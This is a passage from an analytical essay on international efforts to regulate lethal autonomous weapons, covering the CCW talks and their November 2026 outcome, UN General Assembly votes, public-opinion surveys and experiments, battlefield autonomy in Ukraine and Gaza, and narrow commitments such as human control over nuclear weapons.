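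The coalition now agrees with its critics on the main point in dispute. Its 2025 briefing says that autonomous weapons are not a class of weapon like landmines or drones, and could be any system that someone sets to operate autonomously. The coalition has also shifted its legal argument. It still expects machines to have trouble telling civilians from soldiers "at least in the near future", but adds that even a machine that could do so would lack the judgement to apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. This argument is harder for engineers to refute, because lawyers have no formula for proportionality.

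The coalition has kept its name, and the subject has come to sound less like science fiction without any effort on its part. Creutz describes Ukraine and Gaza as testing grounds for autonomous weapons, so a government can no longer easily claim that the subject is premature. But this also weakens the comparison with the blinding laser ban, because states would no longer be banning the weapons before they reach the battlefield.

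In 2025 the coalition widened its work to cover AI systems that help soldiers choose targets while a person still gives the order. It has publicised reports of one such system, Lavender, which Israeli forces are said to have used in Gaza. The campaign can now point to real victims in a current war, which Rosert and Sauer said it lacked. But its target is less distinct. The coalition told the UN in 2024 that the systems reportedly used in Gaza were not autonomous weapons, so the treaty it proposes would not ban them.

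## The UN talks on autonomous weapons and the choice of forum

CCW members began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, a year after Stop Killer Robots launched its campaign. They still have not begun to negotiate a treaty.

For the first three years, CCW members held informal meetings with invited experts. At the end of 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to every CCW member despite its name. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. Many members wanted the review conference of December 2021 to open treaty negotiations. Russia, the United States and India were among the opponents, and the conference agreed only to ten more days of talks. Russia then held up the agenda of the group's next session, in March 2022, so delegates had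 to meet informally. In November 2023 members asked the group to work out elements of an "instrument" by 2026, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

The group finished in September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries accepted a text that defines these weapons. Agreement required major concessions. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026) reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

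### Four years of votes in New York

Since 2023 states have also raised autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution over anyone's objection. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all 193 UN members, votes on a resolution in October or November. The full Assembly, called the plenary, then votes on the same text in December. The table shows how many states voted for, voted against and abstained.

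| Year | First Committee | Plenary | Opponents in the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | vote due in December | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Vote totals differ between the committee and the plenary mainly because some delegations miss a vote. In 2024 five states, including Botswana and Grenada, voted only in the plenary, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Newspapers often compare one year's committee figure with another year's plenary figure, which can make support appear to rise or fall sharply. Support has hardly changed from one year's committee vote to the next.

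The opposition has changed more. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions but against the next two, after President Trump returned to office. Israel went from abstaining to voting against them. Russia and Belarus have voted against all of them.

The requests have also become bolder. In 2023 the Assembly only asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Egypt's representative said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). A year later states arranged talks in New York that were open to every UN member (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). In 2025 they told the CCW to complete its work with a view to future negotiations (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous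 weapons*, 2025), and in October 2026 they asked it to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The resolutions have kept about 160 votes while asking for more each year, which is modest progress.

A government could vote for the 2026 resolution without wanting a treaty, because an instrument can be a voluntary code and the resolution leaves the talks in the CCW, where Russia and the United States can each block the result.

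### What the seven states proposed

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted a proposal for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which was to open on 16 November. All but Belgium, the only NATO member among them, had voted for the nuclear ban treaty in 2017. They wanted the expert group to negotiate a new protocol over 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft that year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). The proposal contained no prohibitions of its own and would have built on the September text.

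Magnus Løvold reported on the talks almost daily and gives the most detailed account of the drafting. He works for Lex International, the pro-treaty fund that Beatrice Fihn directs, so his judgements of who was to blame call for some caution.

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower version that gave negotiators fifteen days in 2027 and fifteen in 2028 to complete a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). That was five more days than the seven wanted, but spread over twice as long. Stop Killer Robots, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch asked for a one-year deadline (Human Rights Watch, 2026, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*).

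### Five days and a night in Geneva

The trouble started the week before, when Russia stalled two smaller CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war. It refused to accept their agendas unless observers spoke only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". Its main target was the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and often uses its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU*, adds that Russia wanted a guarantee that the whole observer segment would stop if any member complained of a breach. Britain and the United States objected too. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda.

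Russia did the same on the first morning of the Review Conference, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador presiding, moved the discussion behind closed doors. On the final day, Egyptian delegates shouted at the chair because several countries outside the convention had been shut out of the room.

A clear majority supported Schialer's mandate early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes word by word how the text then changed. By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Some wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and others wanted new rules only "where necessary".

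On Friday afternoon the chair's side proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates understood, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. Later drafts replaced this with a protocol, then with an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then with the same instrument without that presumption. At about two in the morning, the text on screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By then the majority had given up any commitment that the instrument would be legally binding.

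Russia still objected, reportedly to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its chief delegate reportedly told others that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed. The conference adopted the text shortly before five o'clock on Saturday 21 November. The procedural dispute took up so much of the week that members never reviewed how well the existing protocols were working.

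### Where the main governments stood

Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, The Insider reports. The United States also opposed a binding treaty and proposed that the talks take five years, but it seems to have negotiated differently from Russia. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians were filibustering while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept (Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026)). Løvold's headline blames both countries, though he reports only Russian objections to the two o'clock version. The Americans may have had little left to object to by then.

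Israel also opposed binding rules, according to Khaama Press, citing Reuters. Israel had voted against the Assembly's resolution three weeks earlier.

China abstained on that resolution and then, in Geneva, was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". With Russia almost certain to object, China could favour a protocol with little risk that one would be adopted, so its position in Geneva is poor evidence of what it would sign.

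Ukraine was also open to a protocol, according to LB.ua. Its position is more notable because it is developing autonomous drones for a war it is fighting. But Ukraine had also joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and it stopped observing that treaty when it needed mines.

Reports of the European position are hard to reconcile. Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian article lists European and NATO states among those open to a protocol, but it also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. Both could be true if Britain, France and Germany were willing to let talks on a protocol begin but did not want to be bound by the outcome. France tried to build support for a mixture of binding and non-binding measures, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, and such wording appeared in Friday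 night's drafts.

### What "elaborate" leaves open

Under the compromise, the expert group has two years to write an instrument by consensus. It will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). CCW members would then have to adopt it by consensus. Russia and the United States can therefore block a binding rule either in the group or at the adoption stage.

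UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026, when he leaves office. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding treaty was still open. The wording does leave that path open. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a proposal from Russia, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 it adopted a binding treaty. But unlike the Geneva group, the cybercrime negotiators knew from the start that they were writing a convention, and they could vote if consensus failed.

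### The case for leaving the CCW

Human Rights Watch bases this argument on four features it credits for the success of earlier treaties: common purpose, voting, deadlines and openness. The November conference had almost none of them.

The organisers of the landmine and cluster munition negotiations made sure that participants shared a purpose by choosing who took part. Canada invited governments that already favoured a landmine ban, and states had to endorse a declaration of aims before they could participate fully in the Dublin conference on cluster munitions. In Geneva, delegates who wanted a treaty had to negotiate with others who wanted to prevent one.

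The possibility of a vote changes how reluctant governments bargain, even if nobody calls one, because a delegation that can be outvoted has a reason to offer something in return for an exception. If it has a veto, it can wait until the early morning, when the others are tired and afraid of leaving with nothing. In Løvold's account of the last night, all the concessions came from the majority.

The CCW now has a deadline, but the deadline puts little pressure on anyone if an unenforceable code of conduct would meet it. More than 60 countries do not belong to the CCW, which also limits its openness. Egypt has argued for controls on autonomous weapons since the first Assembly resolution, but it has signed the convention without ratifying it, so it had to protest as a non-party.

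Human Rights Watch proposes either an independent conference, like the one on landmines, or talks under General Assembly rules, like those that produced the nuclear ban. The Assembly is easier for poorer states because they already have missions in New York, and any state can attend. Opponents could therefore take part and dilute the text, though opponents of the nuclear ban boycotted those talks. An independent host can exclude states likely to obstruct the talks, but it then has to persuade other countries that the conference represents more than its like-minded participants.

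Whichever route campaigners choose, the four features help states finish a treaty but have much less effect on how governments outside it behave.

### The case for keeping the powers in the room

The argument for staying in the current forum is that a few countries build most of these weapons, so a rule they reject would not cover most of them. The best precedent is the blinding laser ban, which the United States, Russia and China all joined. But American officers had little interest in those lasers, and there is no evidence yet of similar indifference to autonomous drones.

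The CCW's modest 1996 rules on mines are probably a better guide to what consensus would produce by 2028. Similar rules for autonomous weapons might require states to test them, train the operators and review their legality, which careful armies say they already do. Such rules would have some value if the United States and Russia kept them. But Russia accepted the mine rules in 2005 and has since laid anti-personnel mines over large parts of Ukraine.

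Waiting might help if a more sympathetic government took office in Washington, but the group's two years end in 2028, before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Even then, a new president might not be enough. The Biden administration voted for the first two Assembly resolutions, but in Geneva it too preferred a non-binding code to a treaty.

### Voting inside the CCW

Because consensus is only a custom in the CCW, Rosert and Sauer preferred majority voting there to moving the talks elsewhere. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, says that consensus "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement".

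Voting would be fair because each CCW protocol binds only the members that separately accept it. Russia could lose a vote on autonomous weapons and still have no new duties. Its veto therefore serves to prevent the adoption of a rule that critics could hold against it and that might in time become customary law.

The difficulty is getting to the first vote. Each meeting starts by adopting its rules of procedure, and in November Russia showed that it will withhold agreement at that stage. Members could ask the president to rule that a majority is enough to adopt the rules, then outvote anyone who appealed against the ruling. Russia would certainly call this illegitimate, the United States and India might well agree, and European governments that need the CCW for other purposes would be nervous. If the losers walked out, supporters would still end up with a treaty that the major powers had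 not joined. It would sit beside protocols that Russia and the United States have accepted, which would make their refusal to join a little more conspicuous.

Supporters of a ban can also use the veto. CCW members kept discussing cluster munitions after a separate treaty banned them in 2008, and in November 2011 the United States backed a protocol that would have allowed any made after 1980. The draft failed because about fifty states refused it, thinking it would undercut the ban. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could block a weak instrument in the same way in 2028 if it looked likely to displace a stronger one.

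### A treaty without the leading military powers

If willing states wrote the treaty alone, they would probably start from the proposals of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest. The strictness of the final text would depend on which NATO members took part. Belgium alone could not change much. Germany and the Netherlands would want to keep their automatic air defences and to be allowed to fight beside American units that follow looser rules. They could get that permission, as states did in the cluster munitions treaty.

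Fewer states give their support as the commitment grows. In October 163 states voted for the resolution, and 130 have signalled support for a treaty. About 100 pressed for binding rules in Geneva, about a dozen backed the one-year deadline, and seven put their names to the proposal. These numbers are not strictly comparable, because many countries that vote in New York do not belong to the CCW, but a host government should not expect 163 signatures. The nuclear ban has 75 members, the cluster munitions treaty 112 and the mine ban 162. A treaty on autonomous weapons would leave its members more freedom than any of these, which could attract more states, but the weapons are new and armies are eager for them, so about 112 members seems a reasonable guess. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, which have just left the mine ban, would be unlikely to join while Russia threatens them.

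Such a treaty would probably constrain its members more than the nuclear ban has. The nuclear ban's members had already promised never to acquire the bomb, whereas a middle-sized country can buy cheap drones and equip them with targeting software within a few years. A hundred governments that agreed not to let such drones target people would be giving up a real option. They would also have to stop exporting banned systems, and perhaps the parts for them, which could inconvenience manufacturers elsewhere.

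A treaty without Russia and Israel would do least for people in the wars where armies are already trying these weapons. Neither country would be bound by it, and armies outside the landmine and cluster munition treaties changed their behavior only when they had doubts about the weapon. The treaty would have to influence such armies mainly through their allies. If the German army could not take part in an operation that relied on a banned American drone, Washington would have a practical reason to keep a person in control of the drone. But Germany would have to join the treaty, and it wanted a non-binding agreement.

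### After the conference

Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots said states should reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". States accepted one anyway. Afterwards the coalition complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Fihn said governments were "pushing the can down the road", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The Red Cross committee said states must still find a way to deliver what 163 of them had asked for, but did not say in which forum.

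Løvold was more direct, writing that states serious about the matter would now have to pursue it elsewhere. Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, had already urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process outside the CCW, modelled on the landmine and cluster munition treaties. But The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) quotes Thöni defending the mandate as a "concrete result". Nakamitsu wanted governments to start work on the Monday.

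The seven states have announced no joint plan to move the talks. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, and in October Belgium had warned that failure would weaken confidence in the CCW. Neither country has offered to host a conference. In 1996 Canada issued its invitation five months after the CCW talks on mines disappointed it, and in 2006 Norway announced its talks on cluster munitions as the CCW's review conference was ending. If no government has done the same by the summer of 2027, states will probably have put the effort needed for an alternative into the two-year mandate.

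## Whether publics and armies already treat autonomous weapons as unacceptable

The campaign against landmines could draw on public anger that predated the treaty. If a group of states now writes a treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia and the United States, it will need similar public opposition, because a ban can strengthen disapproval but is unlikely to create it. Pollsters have asked the public about these weapons since 2013, and some armies now use weapons that come close to the definition of an autonomous weapon.

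### What people tell pollsters

Carpenter (2013), in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, reported that 55 per cent of 1,000 Americans surveyed opposed the weapons. People with military ties were more strongly opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops most of all.

The market research company Ipsos has since put the same question to online panels in three surveys. It told people that the United Nations was reviewing weapons that, unlike current drones, were "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention", and asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. In January 2017, 56 per cent were opposed. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of...* (2019) reports a survey of 18,795 adults in late 2018, in which 61 per cent were opposed, 22 per cent in favour and 17 per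 cent unsure. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports almost the same split among 20,505 adults in 28 countries.

The last two surveys were commissioned for the campaign, and their mention of a UN review of "moral implications" may have tilted answers a little in its favor. Respondents got no information about how accurate the weapons were or whether an enemy had them. In ten of the countries, including China, India, Russia and Turkey, the online panels were richer, better educated or more urban than the population. Still, opponents outnumbered supporters in all 28 countries except India.

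Two thirds of the opponents in the 2020 survey agreed that machines should not be allowed to kill. About half worried that nobody would be accountable, and 42 per cent worried about technical failures. Campaigners have sometimes overstated the poll results. *Stopping Killer Robots*, a guide for policy makers from the campaign Stop Killer Robots, cites the polls as evidence of opposition to developing the weapons, but Ipsos asked only about using them in war. People can oppose using a weapon and still want their own country to have it in reserve, as many do with nuclear weapons.

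In 2019, YouGov asked people in ten European countries, on behalf of the campaign, whether their government should work towards an international ban on autonomous weapons. Only 13 per cent said no, according to Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019). The countries included Finland, which has since left the Mine Ban Treaty.

More recent polling is less favourable to campaigners. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a 2025 Gallup poll in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent were in favour, but support rose when the question supposed that another country was building them. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition, co-sponsored the poll.

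*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". The defence system was the least popular use in all nine countries, but its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint only in Britain, at 3.89.

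This does not prove that opposition has fallen since 2020, because the two surveys asked different things. A defence system that destroys "enemy units" sounds more acceptable than a weapon that independently selects targets in war. The result suggests that people dislike autonomous killing more than other military uses of AI, but do not find it abhorrent. People who agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions tended to rate the autonomous system lower, but the belief that AI is good for society predicted a higher rating about four times as strongly. People who thought AI dangerous also gave the system slightly higher ratings. Jungherr and his co-authors suggest that some of them may think their country needs such weapons because the technology is powerful and rivals are developing it.

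### Public opposition and government policy

The theory of stigma depends on voters pressing their governments. If they were doing so, the governments whose publics most oppose autonomous weapons should be the strongest supporters of a treaty. The table compares the late 2018 poll with the positions that governments took in 2026.

| Country | Oppose use in war | Support | Government's position in 2026 |
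|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 78% | 12% | preferred a non-binding agreement |
| South Korea | 74% | 15% | preferred a non-binding agreement |
| Germany | 72% | 14% | preferred a non-binding agreement |
| Mexico | 64% | 28% | co-sponsored the proposal for a protocol |
| Belgium | 63% | 17% | co-sponsored the proposal for a protocol |
| China | 60% | 32% | abstained in New York, open to a protocol in Geneva |
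| Russia | 59% | 18% | opposed negotiations |
| United States | 52% | 24% | opposed a binding treaty |
| Brazil | 46% | 36% | co-sponsored the proposal for a protocol |
| Israel | 41% | 41% | opposed binding rules |

Opposition was highest in Turkey and South Korea, which both have large arms industries and did not want to be bound by a treaty. Brazil helped to lead the push for a treaty, although fewer than half of its respondents opposed the weapons. The poll is eight years older than the diplomacy, so opinion may have changed. But the most likely explanation for the mismatch is that hardly anyone votes on this subject, so opposition in a poll puts little pressure on defence ministries.

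Evidence from the United States is slightly better because it concerns a real dispute. In February 2026 the Pentagon was publicly at odds with the AI company Anthropic over the limits Anthropic set on military use of its models. A poll by the Washington think tank ITIF (2026) found that 53 per cent of Americans would let AI companies forbid uses such as autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, while 29 per cent would make them give the military full access. Support for letting companies set limits was lower among Republicans (43 per cent) than Democrats (58 per cent). The question also covered surveillance, which may account for much of the support.

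### How firm the opposition is

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted that Carpenter's survey had found a settled view. In 2016 he ran two experiments on Americans recruited online. Some answered a plain question about autonomous weapons, and others first read a reason to want them. Support for developing the weapons rose when participants read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and support for using them rose when participants read that they would protect American troops.

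Campaigners had invoked the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that protects people by "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), Carpenter replied to Horowitz that it was wrong to measure conscience by first giving people arguments, and objected that all of his arguments favoured the weapons. Horowitz answered in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that most people know little about the subject, so their opinions depend on how politicians and campaigners present it. He had left out a scenario in which the weapons performed worse, because he expected it to increase opposition that Carpenter had already shown to exist.

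Carpenter may be right about the legal clause, but Horowitz's method is more useful for studying stigma, because a stigma has to withstand the arguments a government will make for the weapon. His experiments don't show what people would think after campaigners had made their own arguments.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested three of the campaigners' arguments: that the machines make mistakes, that nobody is responsible for them, and that death by machine is undignified. In June 2022 they gave 999 Americans a scenario about a UN-mandated force fighting the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a drone whose pilot chooses the target or one whose program does. Both drones keep the UN troops out of danger, so a wish to protect soldiers would not explain any difference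 in the answers.

The researchers divided the respondents at random into five groups and varied what each learned about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. With no information about risk, only 7 per cent preferred the autonomous drone. When both drones were equally likely to make the mistake, the odds of choosing the autonomous one doubled, to roughly 13 per cent of respondents. When the piloted drone was modestly more likely to hit civilians, the odds rose tenfold again, to about 60 per cent. A much larger advantage for the machine added little more. (The paper gives odds ratios for these comparisons; the percentages after the first are conversions.)

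A separate group of 300 Americans guessed the risks themselves, and on average put the chance of misidentifying a target at 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. Much of the opposition therefore rests on a belief about present technology, which engineers may one day prove wrong. About a third of respondents still wanted a human pilot even when told that the autonomous drone was much safer for civilians. Some of them may have disbelieved the figures, so probably at most a third of people in this experiment objected to machine killing whatever its results.

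The other two arguments did worse. Telling people that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no difference to their choice. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 71 per cent thought that being killed by an autonomous drone was neither more nor less dignified than being killed by a piloted one. This weakens the case for Rosert and Sauer's advice to build the campaign on human dignity. Respondents did have moral objections, and 41 per cent thought killing by computer program was less ethical, but in their own words they talked about compassion or said that killing "needs to be done by human hands".

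In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) studied how people judge weapons that are already taboo. In January 2023 they showed 1,046 Americans pairs of military strikes that differed at random in civilian casualties, effectiveness and type of weapon. Casualties mattered most. But with casualties and effectiveness held constant, people still preferred ordinary conventional weapons to cluster munitions, and cluster munitions to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, in that order. They often chose a strike with a favoured weapon even when a disfavoured one would have killed fewer people. In the Nigerian scenario, most people also rejected the autonomous drone when the risks were equal, but there a modest gain in precision was enough to change their minds.

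Even firm public aversion to a weapon has not constrained governments. Cluster munitions rank well below ordinary bombs in Allison's experiment, and the United States sent them to Ukraine anyway. A plurality of Democrats came to support President Biden's decision, while a majority of Republicans opposed it, which suggests that many people took their view from their party.

Respondents in the experiments read that data from earlier operations had established how often each drone made mistakes. This important limitation helps the campaign, because no defence ministry could establish its drones' error rate so easily. Researchers discredited Britain's claims for its M85 submunition, and a government that claimed its drones spared civilians would face similar checks. One well-documented massacre could also turn opinion against the weapons.

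Most of this research is American, but *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, has since repeated the test in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about targeting risk had similar effects in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were the most favourable to autonomous weapons.

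Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, explain why strong moral language in a poll may be a poor guide to how stable an opinion is. In two American surveys, they found that moral conviction was common but that people held it about different things. Someone who believes a machine must never kill may tell a pollster that autonomous weapons cross a moral line, but so may someone who believes armies must protect civilians and opposes the weapons because they seem dangerous for now. If the weapons improve, the second person could come to support them without changing any moral beliefs.

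### What the machines decide in war

Most of the autonomy in Ukraine is used in the last part of a drone's flight. Jamming often cuts the radio link as a drone nears its target, so developers on both sides have added software that steers the drone to a vehicle or soldier the pilot has already selected on the screen. Under the definition in Stop Killer Robots' guide, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has chosen the specific target. It would become one if the pilot sent it over a stretch of front to find a vehicle by itself.

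Engineers can cross that boundary with a software update, and there are signs that both sides are trying. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian strike drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets on its own. Ukraine had an interest in making that claim, but it also had the wreckage. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists as saying that armies have used drones that strike independently in select instances, but not widely. Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) of daily casualties from autonomous weapons in Ukraine. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless Blanchard is counting drones that act on their own only in the final stage of an attack.

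Practical reasons may explain much of the role humans still have in choosing targets. Russian and Ukrainian soldiers drive many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, and the cheap computer on a small drone can easily mistake one side for the other. A commander who keeps a pilot in charge of selecting targets may be worried about hitting his own troops, not about international opinion. Stigma would be a better explanation if an army had a reliable autonomous weapon and left it unused, but there is no clear public example of that.

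Elsewhere, machines mostly propose targets. The American air strikes on Iran in 2026 reportedly relied on AI to select targets, as Jungherr and colleagues note, and reports credited it with letting the United States hit an unprecedented number of them in a short time. A person still approves each strike in such a system. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that this approval tends to become a formality in combat because operators come to trust the software and have only moments to decide. If so, an army can claim human control while software largely decides what to strike.

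Air defence systems such as the American Patriot, which can engage incoming missiles with little human involvement, are autonomous weapons that carry no visible stigma. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries mistook allied aircraft for enemy missiles and killed three airmen, but governments still compete to buy the system.

### What governments admit to

Some armies and manufacturers deny that their systems act without human control. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before. The manufacturer, STM, replied that the drone cannot attack unless an operator gives the order. After journalists reported that Israel's army used an AI system called Lavender to identify militants in Gaza, the army denied using such a system and said that its software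 only helped human analysts.

The most common response is to stress that people are in charge. Even Russia and the United States accepted the CCW's 2019 principle of human responsibility. Russia agrees that people should keep control but wants each state to decide how. In February 2026, while demanding fewer limits on Anthropic's models, the Pentagon said it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement.

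Ukraine has been more inclined to advertise autonomous weapons. In 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then its digital minister, called fully autonomous killer drones a logical and inevitable next step. Ukraine is short of soldiers and wants foreign investors for its drone industry, so it gains from a reputation for advanced technology. Even so, its officials usually promote their drones' accuracy and resistance to jamming, and say little about letting software choose whom to kill.

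When a government denies or plays down what it does, it partly acknowledges a norm against it. Governments accused of using gas do this, but nuclear powers do not. Autonomous weapons fall somewhere in between. Governments that have them boast about the technology but insist that a person makes the decisions, and so concede that a machine should not make them.

But the concession is weak evidence of stigma, because governments would probably talk about human control without it. Officers like to control their weapons for ordinary military reasons, and lawyers want somebody to be answerable for accidents. In September, American and Russian delegates removed a human check on AI-identified targets from the Geneva text. That is better evidence than their governments' statements, and it suggests that both governments endorse human control in general terms but resist being bound by it. Denials like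 STM's are a little more informative, since a firm selling drones might have been expected to welcome the publicity.

### Has the war overtaken the debate?

Blanchard wrote early in 2026 that governments were stuck in a "ban or bust" argument, which treats anything short of a binding treaty as failure, while armies were already using the weapons. From interviews and research with a colleague, he found that officials privately consider many other options. These differ in how strict the rules are, whether they cover human rights and security as well as humanitarian harm, and whether they take the form of a treaty, a political declaration or guidance on existing law. Some officials want one comprehensive agreement, and others would build norms in small steps. Blanchard admits that if officials spoke more openly, they could reveal either hidden agreement or further disagreement.

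A treaty is not the only thing that can influence armies, but it is less clear that an all-or-nothing attitude caused the deadlock. Stop Killer Robots rejects any mandate short of a protocol, but the treaty it proposes would leave many autonomous weapons legal. In Geneva in November 2026, the majority dropped its demand for binding rules, but this did not persuade Russia, which wanted no new rules.

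When critics object that autonomous weapons are already in use, campaigners reply that landmines were too before they were banned. This reply is in tension with the campaign's warning that states must act before the weapons proliferate and the danger becomes irreversible, but both can be true if a late ban is possible but harder than an early one.

The landmine precedent shows that states can ban a weapon already in wide use, and that wide use may even help by producing victims. But many officers already had doubts about mines, whereas jamming makes autonomy more useful every year. Opponents of mines could also prove what had caused an injury, because surgeons could usually recognise a mine wound. To show that a drone chose its own victim, investigators would need its software and flight records, which the explosion often destroys and which the army that launched it has little reason to share.

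## Narrow rules on military AI that major powers accept

Major powers have accepted several narrow rules on military AI, even when they resist a treaty. On 20 November 2026, for example, while CCW delegates in Geneva were still weakening their text on autonomous weapons, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made by AI. Most of these rules restrict only how the technology is used, so states remain free to develop and own it. None is legally binding between states or provides for inspections.

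### Human control over nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi made the best known of these promises in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently. Neither leader signed anything, and the readout does not define human control.

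Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control over nuclear weapons. The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) quotes Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as calling this the first such statement by the two countries. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Sullivan said the statement did not arise from fear that either country was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI.

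The promise was already US policy. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, and Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to do the same. The Lima statement was new mainly because China agreed.

The earlier American, British and French commitment is wider than the Lima one because it also covers the steps that inform a nuclear decision. The difference could matter in a crisis. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty when a satellite system reported American missiles in flight. He correctly judged that the alarm was false. If software had done Petrov's job, the Soviet Union would still have complied with the Lima wording, because its leaders would have decided whether to use nuclear weapons.

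Some countries would give up more than others by making the promise. A state that fears a surprise attack on its leaders has a reason to want retaliation that does not depend on them. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on launch orders after a strike destroyed the leadership, though people still had a role in it. China and the United States gave up less because neither is known to have wanted such a system.

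### The same principle from the General Assembly

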